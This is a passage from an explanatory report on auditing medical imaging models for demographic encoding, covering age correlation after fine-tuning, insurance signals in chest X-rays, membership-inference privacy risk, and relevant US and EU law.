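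| Dataset and model | AUC | Correlation of score with age, healthy eyes | Fall in AUC on age-matched eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA, frozen | 0.826 | 0.26 | 0.042 |
| PAPILA, fine-tuned | 0.827 to 0.837 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.097 to 0.111 |
| ODIR-5K, frozen | 0.827 | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| ODIR-5K, fine-tuned | 0.910 to 0.912 | about 0.15 | 0.011 |

On PAPILA, which has only 420 eyes, the AUC hardly changed, but the score became much more strongly correlated with age. If ages and healthy people's scores are normally distributed, and a clinic accepts an overall false alarm rate of 20% among healthy people, a correlation of 0.26 between age and score gives a false alarm rate of about 28% for people one standard deviation older than average and 12% for people one standard deviation younger. With a correlation of 0.47, the rates are about 34% and 6%.

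Erasure followed by retraining would not have revealed this change, because erasing age and sex from the last layer's features lowered the AUC by similar amounts in the frozen model (0.044) and the fine-tuned ones (0.040 to 0.041). The score checks revealed it because they use the model's own output rather than the output of a newly trained classifier.

The frozen classifier used features from the 16th block, whereas the fine-tuned network predicts from the last one, so the comparison reflects a change of layer as well as fine-tuning. A classifier on the frozen model's last block had an AUC of 0.86, higher than after fine-tuning. The change of layer may therefore account for part of the stronger correlation with age.

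On ODIR-5K, fine-tuning improved accuracy substantially, and the improvement held on age-matched eyes. ODIR-5K is 16 times as large as PAPILA, and age is less closely associated with glaucoma in it, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered. Fine-tuning can also change the features a great deal. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned RAD-DINO, the normalised effective rank, which measures how widely the variance is spread over different directions, fell from 0.51 to 0.15. They tried only one model and one method.

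An audit therefore covers one version of a model. Its conclusions about error rates also depend on the threshold and the patients. At least the score checks should be repeated whenever the model, threshold or patients change, since these checks require no new training and take little time.

### Attributes that nobody recorded

Most of these tests require a record of which group each patient belongs to. *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types* (2025) shows that X-rays contain information about insurance type, which few imaging datasets record. Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues trained networks to tell patients with private insurance from those with Medicaid or Medicare, the two main public programmes in the United States. All patients were under 65, and all X-rays were labelled "no finding" and showed no tubes or other devices.

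The best network predicted patients' insurance with an AUC of 0.70 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.68 on CheXpert. Networks trained on randomly assigned insurance labels did no better than guessing. Age, sex and race together predicted insurance with an AUC of only 0.59, and a network trained only on White patients in MIMIC-CXR still reached 0.70, so demographics explain little of the result. When the image was divided into a three-by-three grid, blacking out any one cell barely reduced accuracy, so the signal is spread over much of the image.

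Chen and colleagues suggest that the signal may come from equipment and care pathways, or from the effects of poverty on the body, such as changes in bone density. It may also come from chronic illness. Americans under 65 generally qualify for Medicare only through long-term disability or certain serious diseases, so the publicly insured group includes people whose X-rays may show signs of illness missing from the labels.

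Chen and colleagues write that models exploit these social signals, but they trained their networks to predict insurance, so whether a network trained to detect disease encodes or uses this information remains untested. The finding still limits what an audit can establish. A hospital could erase race, sex and age from a model's features and find equal error rates across those groups, while the model still missed more disease in patients on Medicaid, a disparity no one could detect without insurance records.

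Race labels are often missing or crude. Askari and Golnari point out that the CheXpert file assigns Hispanic patients to the racial groups instead of recording ethnicity separately, and they excluded patients listed as "Unknown" or "Other". The National Institutes of Health X-rays have no race labels, and Sharma's retinal datasets don't record ethnicity.

Broad categories can hide unequal treatment. Suppose a model misses 19% of disease cases in four fifths of a group and 40% in the remaining fifth. The group's overall rate is 23%, which looks close to a rate of 20% elsewhere. Linear erasure by group can also miss differences within the group. If a feature averages −1 in the larger part of the group, 4 in the smaller part and 0 among everyone else, the group as a whole also averages 0. Erasure would then change nothing, even though the smaller part's average is far from everyone else's.

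An audit should list the attributes and categories it tested. The data can support the claim "We found no difference between Black and White patients," but not "The model is free of demographic bias."

### Encoding does not predict who is identifiable as a training patient

A model can also reveal whether a particular patient was in its training data. If all the training patients had a certain disease, knowing that a patient was among them would disclose that patient's diagnosis. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* examines whether the patients whose demographics are easiest to read are also the easiest to identify as part of the training data.

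Askari and Golnari trained 200 small disease classifiers on the same frozen features. Each trained on a random half of 10,500 patients, with every patient included in the training data of exactly 100 classifiers. For each X-ray, they compared how strongly those 100 classifiers favoured the correct labels with how strongly the other 100 did. For example, if the average score is 2.5 for classifiers that trained on the image and 2.0 for the others, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups, an attacker can use the score to distinguish the two groups with an AUC of 0.76. An AUC of 0.5 would mean that the attacker does no better than chance.

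They then correlated this risk with how strongly the features encoded each patient's sex, race and age, after adjusting for other properties such as the number of images and findings. They counted a correlation as negligible if its whole 95% confidence interval lay between −0.1 and 0.1. All 72 correlations on CheXpert met this standard, as did 22 of the 28 on the National Institutes of Health X-rays. The other six were all for age, but in those cases stronger encoding went with lower risk.

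In classifiers built on RAD-DINO features from CheXpert, erasing demographic information did not protect patients' privacy either. For the riskiest classifier, the privacy attack's AUC was 0.907 before erasure and 0.913 after. The design and length of training affected privacy risk much more than erasure did. The same erasure narrowed the age gap in missed disease, so a measure that improves fairness may do nothing for privacy.

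| Classifier | Diagnostic AUC | Attack AUC | Patients identifiable with an AUC of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.772 | 0.694 | 1.4% |
| One hidden layer, 5 passes through the data | 0.770 | 0.694 | 2.9% |
| One hidden layer, 30 passes | 0.766 | 0.907 | 59.6% |

Longer training made most patients identifiable without improving diagnosis. Patients with many findings, rare findings or unusual features tended to be at greater risk.

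These results come from small classifiers trained on frozen features, and networks trained from end to end may behave differently. The results also cover only one kind of privacy. Sharing patients' features raises another kind, and a hospital that does so should have an auditor measure how strongly the features encode demographic information.

### Legal duties in the United States and the European Union

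In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published the current rule under this section in the Federal Register (2024). In that rule, 45 CFR 92.210 covers "patient care decision support tools". The term includes both software and paper flowcharts for triage, according to *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. It would also include a chest X-ray classifier that supports clinical decisions.

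The provision forbids hospitals and other covered organisations from discriminating through their use of such tools. These organisations must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools with "input variables or factors that measure" race, sex, age or another protected trait, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. They had to comply with these two duties from May 2025. Around that time, the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* warned that HHS's enforcement plans had become less clear.

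The duty to identify tools mainly concerns their inputs. A classifier that receives only pixels has no input variable for race, and the provision does not mention attributes that a network learns to encode. A lawyer might argue that a learned feature from which race can be predicted is a "factor" that measures race, but the wording much better fits a risk calculator that takes race as an input. The general ban still applies to the X-ray classifier, and it concerns how the hospital uses the tool.

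In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the rule that dealt with gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) lists those parts, which do not include 92.210, and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force.

In July 2026, HHS ended disparate-impact liability in its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. A practice with unequal effects on racial groups no longer breaches those regulations unless the discrimination is intentional, though HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), from LeadingAge, an association of service providers for older people, notes that the change is limited to Title VI. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from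 Title VI, so it is uncertain whether unequal error rates between racial groups would breach 92.210 without evidence of intent.

The EU AI Act of 2024 puts its main duties on developers. It classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs certification by an outside body, as most diagnostic software does. Article 10 requires developers of such systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to illegal discrimination, and to act against any they find. The data must adequately represent the people doctors will use the system on. Developers must also document the system's accuracy for specific groups where appropriate.

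The Act therefore deals with data and outcomes, and does not forbid a network to encode race or sex. As adopted, it also lets developers process data on racial or ethnic origin, which EU law otherwise tightly restricts, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system. That could ease the shortage of race labels. As of December 2026, the high-risk duties do not yet bind the makers of X-ray software. They were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year.

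Under both laws, a high probe score would not by itself be a violation. Error rates by group are more relevant evidence. In the United States, so is the list of variables a tool receives.

### Should encoding alone count against a model?

An audit has reason to count encoded demographic information because it creates a risk. Anyone who later adapts a foundation model can use whatever its features encode, and the PAPILA experiment suggests that training on a small dataset with a strong age difference can deepen the dependence on age without this showing in the AUC. Some evidence also suggests that weaker encoding helps. Yang and colleagues found that the disease networks that encoded the least demographic information had smaller average gaps in new hospitals, and Askari and Golnari narrowed an age gap by erasing demographic information.

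Chen and colleagues distinguish biological features, social features such as insurance, and mixtures of the two. They also argue on moral grounds that models should rely as little as possible on purely social features. There is an anatomical reason for a network to encode sex, but it is hard to think of a medical reason for it to encode a patient's insurance. The distinction is not always clear, because if poverty has changed a patient's bones or blood vessels, as Chen and colleagues suggest, the same feature may carry information about both insurance and health.

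A rule against encoding demographics would reject nearly every usable model. It would reject even Glocker and colleagues' untrained backbone and the one trained on everyday photographs. Encoding is also a poor guide to which model depends most on demographics. Of the three chest X-ray models that Sharma tested, RAD-DINO encoded age most strongly, yet its accuracy in detecting an enlarged heart fell the least when Sharma erased age and sex.

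A developer could also easily satisfy a rule based on probe scores without solving anything. They could apply linear erasure and report that a linear probe now performs at chance, although more flexible probes would still succeed. Petersen and colleagues also argue that completely removing demographic information can make a model unfair when groups differ in how often or how severely they are ill.

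Finding that a model encodes demographic information is a better reason to test it further than to reject it. This finding matters more for a foundation model that many hospitals will adapt than for a finished classifier whose error rates an auditor has already checked on local patients. If race can be predicted no more accurately from a medical model's features than from those of a backbone trained on photographs, the developer has little to justify on that basis alone. If it can be predicted much more accurately, the developer should have to show that diagnosis needs the extra information.
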